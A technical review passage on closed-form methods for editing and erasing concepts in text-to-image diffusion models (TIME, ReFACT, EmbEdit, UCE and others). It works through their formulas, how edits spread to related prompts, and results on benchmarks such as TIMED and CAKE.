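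Orgad and colleagues found the closed-form solution numerically unstable when λ was below 0.01, even on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They don't explain why, but the formula suggests that rounding error is the cause. The weights should stay the same in any direction that the source embeddings do not use. The formula multiplies the old weights by λ, adds the much larger sum Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ, and then in effect divides by λ in those directions. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the addition rounds off the last digits of the small numbers. The division then magnifies the error, by 100 when λ is 0.01 and by 100,000 when λ is 0.00001. Orgad and colleagues note that one could instead minimise the loss step by step, but that would add settings to tune, and they did not pursue it.

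Weak regularisation also causes problems in language models. *FisherEdit* (2026) describes a test of AlphaEdit, which applies edits in successive batches. With λ at 0.00001, the weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude as editing continued, but at 0.001 and above they stayed bounded. This failure builds up over many edits, whereas TIME's can occur in a single edit. The λ thresholds for the two methods are not comparable because the scale of λ depends on the vectors in the formula.

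### Prompt variants and other settings

"Roses" has a slightly different embedding in "a photo of a pack of roses" than in "a pack of roses", because the words before it differ. An edit computed from one wording fits that wording best. TIME therefore adds three variants of each prompt, beginning with "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". It pairs the tokens within each variant and includes all the pairs in the same sum. At λ = 0.1, the variants raised generality from 60.2% to 67.8% and lowered specificity from 67.8% to 65.4%.

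Editing the key matrices as well as the value matrices had a similar effect. When the variants were used, editing only the value matrices gave 59.8% generality and 69.4% specificity.

The evidence for this exact combination of settings is weak. Its harmonic mean was 66.6%, compared with 66.3% for the edit without variants at λ = 0.01, and with only eight edits a difference that small could easily be chance.

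The two implementations described here have different defaults, which can mislead someone trying to reproduce the results. The code that Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov released leaves the key edit and the prompt variants off by default, while the version in the Diffusers library, documented in Hugging Face's *Text-to-image model editing*, turns both on. The Diffusers version also requires the destination prompt to contain every word of the source prompt. It restores the original weights before each new edit, so a user who wants two edits in the same model has to turn that off.

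### Diff-QuickFix

The alternative is to edit the text encoder, which changes the embeddings that reach the cross-attention matrices and leaves the matrices themselves unchanged. Diff-QuickFix does this with nearly the same formula as TIME. It changes only W_out, the last of the four matrices in the encoder's first self-attention layer, the layer that causal tracing had identified. The first three matrices let each token gather information from earlier tokens, and W_out transforms the result before it leaves the layer.

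To replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the editor runs the layer on both phrases. The key k is the vector that reaches W_out at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". The value v is what the old W_out puts out at the last token of "Taj Mahal". For N such pairs the new matrix is:

W′_out = (λW_out + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

This is TIME's solution with k in place of c, and the inverse exists for the same reason. Each prompt contributes only one token, so the two prompts don't have to share any words.

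Basu and colleagues report that an edit takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than methods that remove concepts by fine-tuning the U-Net, with comparable results. When they updated facts such as the identity of the US president, the average CLIP-Score between the pictures and the outdated fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new fact rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Replacing the Eiffel Tower worked less well, because the tower still appeared when a prompt described the scenery of Paris without naming the tower. They tested the method on styles, objects and facts, but not on implicit assumptions such as the colour of roses.

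### ReFACT

ReFACT also edits one matrix in the text encoder, but in a different kind of layer and with a target that it has to search for. Each of the encoder's feed-forward networks has two matrices with a non-linear step between them. ReFACT changes the second matrix in one of these networks, treating it as an associative memory, as ROME does in language models.

Suppose the edit should make "The President of the United States" produce Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. The key k* is the average of the vectors that reach the matrix at the last token of the subject, "States", over several prompts that contain the phrase. To find the value, ReFACT tries out vectors v as the layer's output at that token and improves them by gradient steps. Write E_v(s) for the encoding of the whole prompt at its end marker when v is in place. Write x₁ for the target "Joe Biden", and x₂ to x_N for contrasting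 texts, which include "Donald Trump" and unrelated captions such as "A cat". With d as the straight-line distance between two encodings, the search looks for:

v* = argmin_v exp(d(E_v(s), E(x₁))) / Σⱼ exp(d(E_v(s), E(xⱼ)))

The fraction is small when the prompt's encoding is much closer to "Joe Biden" than to the other texts. Arad and colleagues found that minimising this fraction worked better than minimising only the distance to the target.

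ReFACT then writes the pair into the matrix with Bau and colleagues' formula, in which Λ now has an exact value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, because the denominator of Λ cancels. The formula has no λ, so the result at that key is not a compromise with the old weights. C, which here summarises keys from Wikipedia text, protects everything else by steering the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. In the toy edit, with C equal to the identity matrix, the new weights would be (1, 0) and the blueness exactly 1. TIME approaches the same result as λ shrinks towards zero.

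Arad and colleagues compared the two methods on TIME's test set and on RoAD, a collection of 90 test edits to roles (who the Prince of Wales is) and appearances (apples that look like avocados):

| Test set | Model | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME's | Unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| TIME's | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| TIME's | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
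| RoAD | Unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

TIME's scores on its own test set differ from those Orgad and colleagues published, most likely because Arad and colleagues evaluated the edits with a larger version of CLIP. ReFACT still has a large lead on that test set, which is the comparison that matters for implicit assumptions. The RoAD figures are less fair to TIME because "apple" and "avocado" share no words, so Arad and colleagues could apply TIME only to the padding for the appearance edits.

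ReFACT attributes its lead to where it makes the edit, in the text encoder's feed-forward layer instead of cross-attention. As evidence, it reports that TIME did not improve on RoAD's ten tuning edits when made to edit only the end marker or to aim straight at the target prompt. But it did not test TIME with a searched target, which may matter more than the place of the edit. ReFACT's search for the best layer also suggests that the place matters less. On the eight tuning edits from TIME's data, its efficacy was between 91% and 99% at each of the 11 encoder layers tried, much as ROME succeeded at nearly every layer of a language model.

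ReFACT changes only 0.24% of the model's weights, but the search takes up to two minutes per edit. It also handles faces badly. In an edit meant to add glasses to a celebrity, ReFACT altered the whole face, and TIME preserved it better. The published settings are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that ReFACT needed tuning by hand for SD-XL.

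### Changing a single word's embedding

EmbEdit, proposed by He and colleagues, makes the smallest change. The text encoder first looks up a stored vector for each token, which does not depend on the neighbouring words. EmbEdit adjusts only the stored vector for "roses", 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, until the encoder's output for the source prompt is close to its output for the destination prompt. It uses gradient steps instead of a closed formula, and stops when the squared difference between the two outputs has fallen to 20% or 30% of its starting value. Restoring the old vector undoes the edit.

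With EmbEdit, a prompt that does not contain the edited token gives exactly the same picture as before, which neither TIME nor ReFACT can guarantee. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, EmbEdit's efficacy was 93.2%, against 87.2% for TIME. On SD-XL, its generality was 77.9%, against 51.4% for TIME with λ at 50. However, the edit also does not affect a synonym that has its own token, because that token has its own stored vector.

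### Fine-tuning the text encoder

The alternative to all these methods is ordinary training. Orgad and colleagues compared TIME with ten-minute runs that trained the text encoder for 4,000 steps, using seven strengths of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The best harmonic mean of generality and specificity among these runs was 52%, against 67% for TIME. One run reached 74% generality, higher than TIME's, but its specificity was only 21%.

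Weight decay is a poor substitute for the second term in TIME's loss, because it pulls the encoder's weights towards zero rather than towards their old values. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.01, 200 times the 0.00005 that Arad and colleagues used in their own trial.

Their trial is therefore a better test, though also a preliminary one. They trained only the matrix that ReFACT edits and added a penalty for moving away from its old weights, but the results were still poor. After they had trained the model to show the Eiffel Tower for the Tower of Pisa, "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" gave a tower and no couple, and "The Colosseum" gave the Eiffel Tower. Two failures in a quick trial do not rule out a careful fine-tuning recipe, but they do show that the closed-form methods, besides being faster, have a built-in limit on unwanted changes that training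 needs extra work to match.

### What the model must already be able to draw

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, given suitable pictures. TIME cannot, and its formula shows why. Every target is the old matrix times a destination embedding, vᵢ* = Wcᵢ*. Put that into the solution and W comes out as a common factor:

W′ = WT, with T = (λI + Σᵢ cᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

T depends only on the prompts and on λ. It is the same for keys and values in all 16 layers, since every layer receives the same embeddings. Replacing the 32 matrices therefore has the same effect as keeping the old ones and first multiplying every token embedding by T. T turns the plain embedding of "roses" into nearly the blue one, from which the old matrices compute nearly the same keys and values as they would for blue roses.

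This probably explains the correlation of 0.73 between TIME's success and the unedited model's success on explicit prompts. It also affects how to read TIME's published scores, because the test set was filtered to 104 pairs for which CLIP recognised the wanted attribute in at least 80% of the unedited model's pictures for explicit versions of the related prompts. Anyone who edits a model without that check should expect lower scores.

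ReFACT has a similar limit. Its search targets the encoding of text the model can already interpret, so it cannot give a role to a person who was absent from the model's training data. Arad and colleagues suggest two stages for this case. First, DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that learns a new subject from a few pictures, attaches the person to a made-up token. ReFACT then redirects "The President of the United States" to a phrase containing that token. In a preliminary trial, the ordinary phrase produced the new face, but the approach shares DreamBooth's weaknesses, including lower-quality and less varied pictures.

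## How far an edit spreads beyond its prompt

TIME computes its edit from one source prompt, but the model then uses the new matrices for every prompt. After the edit from "a pack of roses" to "a pack of blue roses", the output for "a vase of roses" should change, but the output for "a poppy field" should not. The solution from the previous section also determines how much the keys and values of these other prompts change.

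### The spread formula

Take an edit to a single embedding c with target v*. The condition for the new matrix is:

W′(λI + ccᵀ) = λW + v*cᵀ

Subtracting W(λI + ccᵀ) from both sides removes λW and leaves:

(W′ − W)(λI + ccᵀ) = (v* − Wc)cᵀ

Multiplying cᵀ by the bracket gives (λ + ‖c‖²)cᵀ, so multiplying it by the inverse of the bracket only divides it by λ + ‖c‖². The change in the matrix is therefore (v* − Wc)cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²), and any other embedding x changes by:

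W′x − Wx = (v* − Wc)(c·x) / (λ + ‖c‖²)

The first factor, v* − Wc, is the gap that the edit should close, here the difference between a blue rose and a plain one. The edit also shifts every other embedding by this difference, scaled by that embedding's dot product with c. An embedding orthogonal to c doesn't move, and one with a negative dot product moves away from the target.

In the toy edit, c = (1, 0) and blueness should rise from 0 to 1. A related prompt, r = (0.8, −0.6), should also turn blue, but a neighbour, p = (0.6, 0.8), should not. Their overlaps with c are 0.8 and 0.6.

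| λ | Source c | Related r | Neighbour p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The related prompt always moves 80% as far as the source prompt, and the neighbour 60%. In this case λ sets the strength of the edit but not its selectivity, which depends entirely on the text encoder's embeddings.

Even so, λ can affect which pictures change, because people see a flower as either blue or red. Suppose petals look blue once their blueness passes 0.5. With λ at 0.1, all three prompts give blue flowers, including the poppy prompt. With λ at 0.4, only the two rose prompts do, and with λ at 1, none does. The best λ then depends on this threshold, which can differ between edits.

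### Where the formula stops being exact

A real edit sums over all the tokens in the prompt and its variants. The change then becomes:

W′x − Wx = Σᵢ (vᵢ* − Wcᵢ)cᵢᵀ (λI + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹ x

The inverse no longer reduces to a single number, so each source embedding changes the effect of the others, and λ now alters the ratios. Words before "blue" have no gap to close, but they still matter because they appear in the inverse, where they limit how much the matrix changes along their own directions.

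We can add a second token of this kind to the toy prompt, a = (0.6, −0.8), with a target equal to its present output of 0. With λ = 0.1, the related prompt now moves only 0.36, because it lies close to the added token, while the neighbour moves 0.97. With λ = 1, they move 0.28 and 0.38. The example is contrived, but it shows that overlap with the edited word doesn't alone determine how far the edit spreads when a full prompt is edited.

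The image network also makes an edit's effect harder to predict. New keys pass through the softmax function, so the same change can redirect a lot of attention in one picture and almost none in another. The result then runs through the later layers at each of the 50 steps, where a small change early on may decide the colour of a whole flower. A poppy that receives the shift from a plain rose to a blue one might come out blue, rose-shaped or unchanged. The formula is most useful for working out which prompts are at risk, but someone has to generate the pictures to see what happens to them.

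### The test on 104 edits

Orgad and colleagues built TIMED, the test set used for TIME's published scores, to measure how far an edit spreads. Each entry has five related prompts that should follow the edit, which test generality, and five neighbouring prompts that should not, which test specificity. Over the 104 edits that passed the filter, generality and specificity were each calculated from 12,480 images.

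TIME scored 88% on efficacy, measured on the source prompts, and 69% on generality, measured on related prompts. A fair ceiling is the unedited model's score when the prompt states the attribute outright, which was 98% for the source prompts and 95% for the related ones. Against that ceiling, the edit achieved 89% of the possible gain on the source prompts and 69% on the related ones.

The average for generality combines easy and hard cases. In the green-dog entry, two of the related prompts, "An angry dog" and "A pixel art of a dog", repeat the word "dog". The edit can affect prompts without that word, such as "A puppy", "A bulldog" and "A chihuahua", only if their embeddings are similar to those of the edited prompt.

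The neighbours, on which specificity fell from 90% to 68%, were chosen to be close to the edit, like the wolf in the green-dog entry. Orgad and colleagues found little change far from the edit. They generated pictures for 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, dividing the captions among the 104 edited models. The average CLIP-Score fell from 31.24 to 30.88. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10. This is what one would expect if the spread depends on overlap. It also means that an editor who checks only general image quality can miss unwanted changes to closely related subjects, such as a wolf turning green.

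### Trading generality for specificity

In the tuning runs described earlier, raising λ from 0.1 to 100,000 lowered generality by almost four points for each point of specificity gained. The toy edit suggests that generality falls this much because a larger λ weakens the edit everywhere, including where the editor wants it. Orgad and colleagues tried 32 combinations of λ, prompt variants and edited matrices, and none scored above 66% on both measures.

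One of their edits places cows on a beach. With a small λ, the edit also moves paintings of cows to the beach, as it should, but it wrongly moves goats there too. As λ grows, the goats return to their usual surroundings, and eventually the painted cows do too.

They used λ = 0.1 for every edit in the main test and found it too mild for some edits and too aggressive for others. They propose choosing λ for each edit, or finding another penalty that improves the trade-off. Tuning λ for each edit would help most where a threshold like the one in the toy example lies between the relatives and the neighbours. In the single-embedding case, no value of λ will separate a relative from a neighbour that overlaps more with the source.

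### Which prompts ought to change

All these scores depend on someone's list of which prompts an edit should affect. In *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose a strict rule that the edited model should treat every paraphrase of the source prompt as it would treat the target prompt, and respond to all other prompts as it did before the edit. "A chihuahua" is not a paraphrase of "A dog", so a green chihuahua is an error under this rule, although TIMED counts it as a success.

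The strict rule suits facts about one person. An edit to "the U.S. president" should also change "the leader of the United States", because both refer to the same individual, but it should not change the country's flag. The rule is too narrow for most implicit assumptions, because someone who wants dogs to be green by default presumably wants chihuahuas to be green too.

Edits to professions are harder to judge. When Orgad and colleagues edited "physician" to reduce the model's preference for men, the change also affected neurologists and surgeons. Both are physicians, so most people would probably accept this. But an edit to one profession can also shift an unrelated one, and Orgad and colleagues call it debatable whether that is desirable. The formula depends on embeddings, not job descriptions, so it doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The person making the edit has to decide which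 prompts should change and which shouldn't, preferably by listing both before looking at any results.

If a prompt already determines the attribute, an edit should not change the result. The pregnant doctor mentioned earlier was always a woman after the physician edit, but this is limited evidence because the edit and the word "pregnant" both pushed towards women. The unedited model generated women for only about 12% of its physician prompts. Edits that push against the prompt are a better test. After edits towards men, prompts of the form "a female [profession]" still produced women 99.7% of the time, compared with 100% before. After edits towards women, accuracy on prompts that asked for men fell somewhat more, from 94% to 88.4%.

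### Does overlap predict the damage?

Most of the later evidence comes from erasure, where researchers have measured side effects on many more concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, using 5,056 prompts about everyday objects in different sizes, colours and materials. Among the concepts that should have been preserved, those with CLIP text embeddings closer to that of the erased concept were damaged more. UCE, the closed-form method among the six, did the least damage but still reduced accuracy on these concepts from 92% to 67%. After "blue couch" was erased, the edited models could no longer produce a blue chair.

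The spread formula predicts roughly this pattern, although UCE has extra terms to protect other concepts and most of the other methods use training. *ChainEdit* mentions a similar proposal for language models, that editing one fact is more likely to affect others with similar embeddings.

Removing a concept can also damage distant concepts that share its features. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that removing the yellow cartoon character Pikachu also affected bananas and lemons. With UCE, the share of banana prompts that produced a banana fell from 80% to 60%, but they generated only ten pictures per word, so this is a difference of two pictures. With ESD, which fine-tunes the model, the share fell to 20%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

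Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, generated 500 pictures for each of 25 concepts before and after erasing others. The damage was mostly local. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, harmed other breeds and left most vehicles and buildings alone. But two findings go beyond simple overlap:

- The damage was asymmetric. Erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.
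- "Bell cote" and "oboe", which the unedited model drew correctly only about 60% of the time, got worse whatever the erased concept was.

Neither contradicts the formula. Two edits can affect each other unequally because the gap v* − Wc and the length of c differ between them, even though the dot product is the same in both directions. A concept that the model can barely draw is close to its threshold, so a small shift could push it over.

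Bui and colleagues also varied the replacement. Replacing the English springer with another spaniel preserved other concepts better than replacing it with something unrelated or an empty prompt. A synonym did even less damage but failed to remove the breed. Closer replacements may do less damage because they make the gap in the formula smaller, so every other prompt moves less. This explanation is only an analogy, because the formula describes a single matrix and their definition of erasure concerns the whole model's output.

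Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some of the damage is unavoidable. They record the activations that many prompts produce in a cross-attention layer and measure κ, the share of a concept's region that other concepts also occupy. Their estimate for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 0.89 for dogs, which overlap with puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles. They then prove a lower bound:

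γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, L limits how fast the output can change as activations move, and γ bounds the average movement in the activations of other prompts. The reasoning is that an erasure has to move every activation that yields a dog by some minimum distance, and most of those activations are in regions shared with other concepts. The proof assumes that L and this minimum distance exist.

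Their experiments with 13 erasure methods fit the bound. STEREO, a fine-tuning method built to resist attempts to recover the erased concept, let it reappear in only 3.5% of pictures from indirect prompts, such as a jockey at a racetrack after horses were erased. But it scored 18 out of 100 for preserving neighbouring concepts. SEOT, which alters text embeddings while the model runs, scored 85 for neighbours but let the erased concept reappear 24.5% of the time. STEREO's score for neighbours was 32 when it erased castles and less than 2 when it erased dogs.

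The theorem does not cover changing a default, which is a milder task than erasure because the model may still draw a red rose when someone asks for one. But an edit meant to affect every rose prompt faces a similar problem wherever roses and poppies share activations. Overlap in the text embeddings is not the only cause. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap in FLUX's T5 text embeddings for any of five concepts, yet erasure on FLUX still especially harmed neighbouring concepts.

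### New wordings and other languages

TIMED's related prompts are short and close to the source prompt. Gu and colleagues wrote a harder test, CAKE, with 100 entries about people in well-known roles. One edit makes Tim Cook the president of the United States. Further prompts add a context ("the president of the United States eating an apple"), reword the role ("the leader of the United States"), or request the country's flag or currency, which should not change. A second edit makes Jeff Bezos the male lead of *Titanic*, and other prompts put both men in one picture. A picture passes if its CLIP-Score against the target text is close enough to the scores of the unedited model's pictures of the target.

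| Method | Efficacy | Added context | Paraphrase | Both edits in one picture | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 97% |
| TIME | 4% | 13% | 10% | 5% | 86% |
| ReFACT | 34% | 42% | 34% | 36% | 31% |
| EMCID | 83% | 48% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| MPE | 94% | 89% | 63% | 73% | 71% |

EMCID spreads its edit over several layers of the model. MPE uses a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rewrite the prompt without changing the diffusion model.

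Gu and colleagues conclude that the weight edits attach to a piece of text and do not carry over to the fact behind it. The results in the table support this, but most of EMCID's loss came from adding a context, which lowered its score from 83% to 48%. The paraphrase lowered it by only another 9 points. MPE lost 26 points to paraphrases, more than any of the weight edits did, because the language model has to recognise the reworded role before it can replace it.

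ReFACT's specificity is 31%, far below the 89% that Gu and colleagues measured for it on RoAD, the earlier set of role edits. A likely reason is that ReFACT ties its edit to the last token of the subject, here "States", which is also the last token of "flag of the United States". Prompt rewriting can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from Gu and colleagues, it turns a request for the flag into a request for Tim Cook.

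TIME's poor result on CAKE is weak evidence about how well it edits implicit assumptions, because CAKE's source and target texts share almost no words and Gu and colleagues had to use an adapted version of TIME. On TIMED, with their new scoring, TIME reached 85% efficacy, 79% generality and 82% specificity, ahead of ReFACT on the first two. Arad and colleagues had found the opposite order, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the scoring. Under the new scoring, 51% of the unedited model's pictures for related prompts already passed, so TIME's 79% generality is a smaller improvement than it seems.

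The evidence on other languages also comes from erasure. Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 English prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese and ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For artists' styles, UCE reduced the share of pictures with the style from 64% to 36% in English and from 44% to 20% in translation. For trademarked characters, the share fell from 68% to 3% in English and from 51% to 1% in translation. Proportionally, erasure worked at least as well in translation as in English. But "Pikachu" and most artists' names are spelled the same in all these languages, so the result may not extend to ordinary words, where an edit to "roses" would have to reach "Rosen" and "rosas".

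Chinese prompts are a stricter test because Chinese shares no spelling with English. When the model supports Chinese, *OPSD-Erase* (2026) uses short Chinese prompts for half of its test and new English sentences, such as "I spotted a cat near a window", for the other half. This is meant to show whether a method has changed the concept or only the sentence patterns it trained on. *EMMA* (2025) goes further, using prompts that describe a concept without naming it.

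### Subclasses and combinations

An edit can change neighbouring concepts that it should leave alone and still miss things that belong to the edited concept. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" with UCE, prompts for particular vehicles, such as "a red car", still produced vehicles 94% of the time, down from 96%. Results for animals and furniture were similar. After "bird" was erased, the models still drew red birds. Edits evidently don't follow the hierarchy people have in mind, in which every car is a vehicle. Changing the default for "flower" may therefore leave roses and tulips as they were.

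Erasing an object can also shift its attribute to another object in the prompt. Saha and colleagues asked for an erased object with an attribute, next to an object that the edit should have left alone, such as a wooden bench and a bird. In some pictures the bench disappeared and the bird turned wooden. The unedited model gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of pictures. UCE raised this to 52%, the smallest increase among the six methods.

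A test with one object per picture would miss this. TIMED's sample entry contains only single animals, so it does not show whether the cat stays grey in "a dog and a cat".

### Implied facts

If a model is edited so that apples are blue, a realistic picture of something made from apples may have to change too. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, using unified multimodal models, in which one system produces both text and pictures. They edit a fact on the text side with MEMIT and two similar methods, then ask for a picture without stating the new fact. For each attribute, such as colour or material, they test up to four stages: the object alone, the object in a realistic setting, a scene with several objects, and a product or use that should inherit the attribute.

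Most of the edits did not carry over to the pictures. The edited models gave the new answer in text up to about 92% of the time for some types of fact, but the best combination of model and method produced the right picture only 18.5% of the time. Having the model first write out its answer and then draw from that text raised the score for every combination, in one case from 9.7% to 28.3%. Even with this help, accuracy in the later stages was 35% to 40% lower than for the object alone. Gao and colleagues applied the edits one after another to the same model, so accumulated edits may have caused some of the failures.

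These edits were made on the language side. TIME edits cross-attention, which is much closer to the image, so it might do better on the first stage, but it has no obvious advantage on the last. An edit to "apple" affects cider only to the extent that the two embeddings overlap, whether or not the cider should change.

A low score on implied facts is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because unedited models often miss such facts. *KnowVis* (2026) gave image models 240 prompts that depend on knowledge of the world, and 27% of the pictures passed. When the prompts were rewritten to state the relevant facts as direct visual instructions, 41% passed. On the prompts that required the model to recall an unstated fact, the pass rate rose from 33% to 67%. An editor should therefore check how often the unedited model gets the colour of cider right before blaming the edit for a wrong colour.

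## Protecting other concepts and making many edits

People who maintain an image model usually need to change more than one default. TIME can compute several edits at once by adding the terms for each edit to both sums in its solution. Orgad and colleagues tried this with 82 edits from their test set, raising λ from 0.1 to 1,000. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity was only 47%, compared with 68% for single edits and 90% for the unedited model. CLIP therefore classified more than half of the pictures for neighbouring prompts as having an unwanted attribute.

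The spread formula suggests that this happens because every edit shifts every overlapping embedding, so a prompt fairly close to ten source prompts receives ten partial shifts. Raising λ does not protect such a prompt in particular, because λ penalises changes in all directions equally. With TIME, the editor cannot specify that poppies, for example, should stay red.

### A list of concepts to preserve

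UCE adds that option. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, keep the first term of TIME's loss and replace the general penalty with one term for each concept on a list. Write cᵢ for the embeddings to edit, vᵢ* for their targets and pⱼ for the embeddings to preserve:

L(W′) = Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

The second sum is zero when the new matrix gives every preserved concept its old output. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for W′, as with TIME, gives:

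W′ = (Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + W Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

TIME is the special case of UCE in which the list contains no real concepts. If the preserved vectors are the 768 unit vectors that each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and each of their terms has weight λ, the weighted products pⱼpⱼᵀ add up to λI and the formula becomes TIME's solution. In effect, TIME protects 768 arbitrary directions equally, rather than the directions of named concepts that UCE protects.

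The inverse in UCE's formula exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together span the embedding space, and short lists cannot do this. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add the unit vectors to the list of concepts to preserve. This gives UCE a penalty like TIME's, and preserved concepts can change slightly.

The toy edit shows what a list can and cannot do. The source c = (1, 0) should rise from 0 to 1, the neighbour p = (0.6, 0.8) should stay at 0, and the related prompt r = (0.8, −0.6) should turn blue along with the source. Leaving out the unit vectors, UCE gives:

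| Edit | Source c | Related r | Neighbour p |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, λ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| UCE, preserving p | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| UCE, preserving p and also editing r | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| UCE, preserving both p and r | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With the neighbour p on the protected list, the new weights are (1, −0.75). The source reaches its target and p does not change, but the related prompt r overshoots to 1.25. The second weight has to be negative to cancel the blueness that the first gives p, and it makes r bluer because r's second entry is also negative. Protecting one prompt can therefore increase the change in another that is neither edited nor protected. An editor who cares about r can add it to the edits with a target of 1, which brings all three prompts close to their intended values.

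If r joins the preserved list instead, no edit can be exact, because two weights can satisfy two independent conditions and there are now three. UCE spreads the error, so the source moves only halfway to its target and both preserved prompts move too. The result matches TIME's with λ = 1 because p and r are perpendicular and have length 1, so their outer products with themselves sum to the identity matrix.

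The unit vectors have a similar effect. If we add them at full weight to the list that contains only p, the source reaches 0.45 and the neighbour moves by 0.16.

### Erasing up to 1,000 artists

To erase an artist, UCE sets the target to the model's output for a neutral word such as "art". Like Diff-QuickFix, it uses only the last token of each text. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them in one calculation and put the rest on the preserved list. They then generated pictures for 30,000 ordinary captions from MS-COCO. In the table, FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance from real pictures, so lower is better. LPIPS measures how different pictures from the same prompt and seed look before and after the edit.

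| Artists erased | FID | CLIP-Score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 31.3 | – |
| 1 | 14.4 | 31.4 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 15.1 | 31.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 30.1 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.4 | 21.1 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.5 | 16.8 | 0.47 |

Quality held until about 100 artists had been erased, although individual pictures had already changed noticeably by then. By 500 erasures, the model no longer followed captions unrelated to painting. Gandikota and colleagues infer that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities.

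The toy edit suggests another possible cause, which nobody has tested. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 entries, and the test imposes 1,000 conditions. If the artists' embeddings point in enough different directions, no matrix can meet all the conditions, and the solution is a compromise like the last row of the toy table. In a least-squares fit of this kind, an edit closes on average a fraction of its gap equal to the number of dimensions divided by the number of conditions, which is two thirds in the toy and 77% here.

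This is harmless for one erasure because the error is spread thinly over 999 other artists. With 500 erasures, each preserved artist receives 500 small errors, many of which probably point in the same direction because every erasure has the same target, "art". A shortage of dimensions alone cannot explain the collapse, because the number of conditions was 1,000 in every row while the number of edits grew.

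Erasing a few unrelated objects may not require a list of concepts to preserve. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, including churches, golf balls and French horns, without such a list. An image classifier recognised the object in 78.2% of pictures before the edit and 2.6% after it. Its accuracy on the other nine kinds rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. Erasing all ten together reduced accuracy on them to 4.0% and lowered the CLIP-Score on ordinary captions only from 31.32 to 31.02.

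### Confining the edit to unused directions

UCE did less well in a later test on the same ten objects. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, point out that a least-squares fit minimises the total error and need not pass through any particular point. An edit can therefore change a concept even if it is on UCE's list of concepts to preserve.

They prove a theorem about how far. For a single edit, UCE changes the matrix by (v* − Wc)cᵀN⁻¹, where N is the sum of ccᵀ and all the products pⱼpⱼᵀ. The movement of a preserved concept p, as a fraction of the movement of the source, is therefore:

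cᵀN⁻¹p / cᵀN⁻¹c

By the theorem, if this ratio is at least some positive number, p moves at least that fraction as far as the source. This follows almost directly from UCE's formula, but it lets an editor check every concept before generating any pictures. In the toy example, the ratio for p is 0 when p alone is on the list and 0.6 when r is also on it.

Their own method has two steps, each a projection:

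1. Choose the replacement. The editor may name several safe concepts instead of one. With their embeddings as the columns of a matrix S, the method takes the combination of them that lies closest to the unwanted concept, c* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc, where ⁺ marks a form of inverse that also works when the columns overlap. A closer replacement generally means a smaller change to the weights.
2. Compute the edit, allowing only changes that leave every preserved embedding's output as it was.

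For the second step, write Π for the matrix that strips from a vector everything that a combination of preserved embeddings could produce. With v* = Wc*, the change is:

W′ − W = (v* − Wc)(Πc)ᵀ / ‖Πc‖²

This has the same form as the spread formula, but without λ and with Πc in place of c. The edit maps the source exactly to its target and leaves the listed concepts unchanged. But if the source lies almost entirely within the span of the preserved concepts, Πc is short and the division makes the weight change large, which can disturb any prompt that is not on the list.

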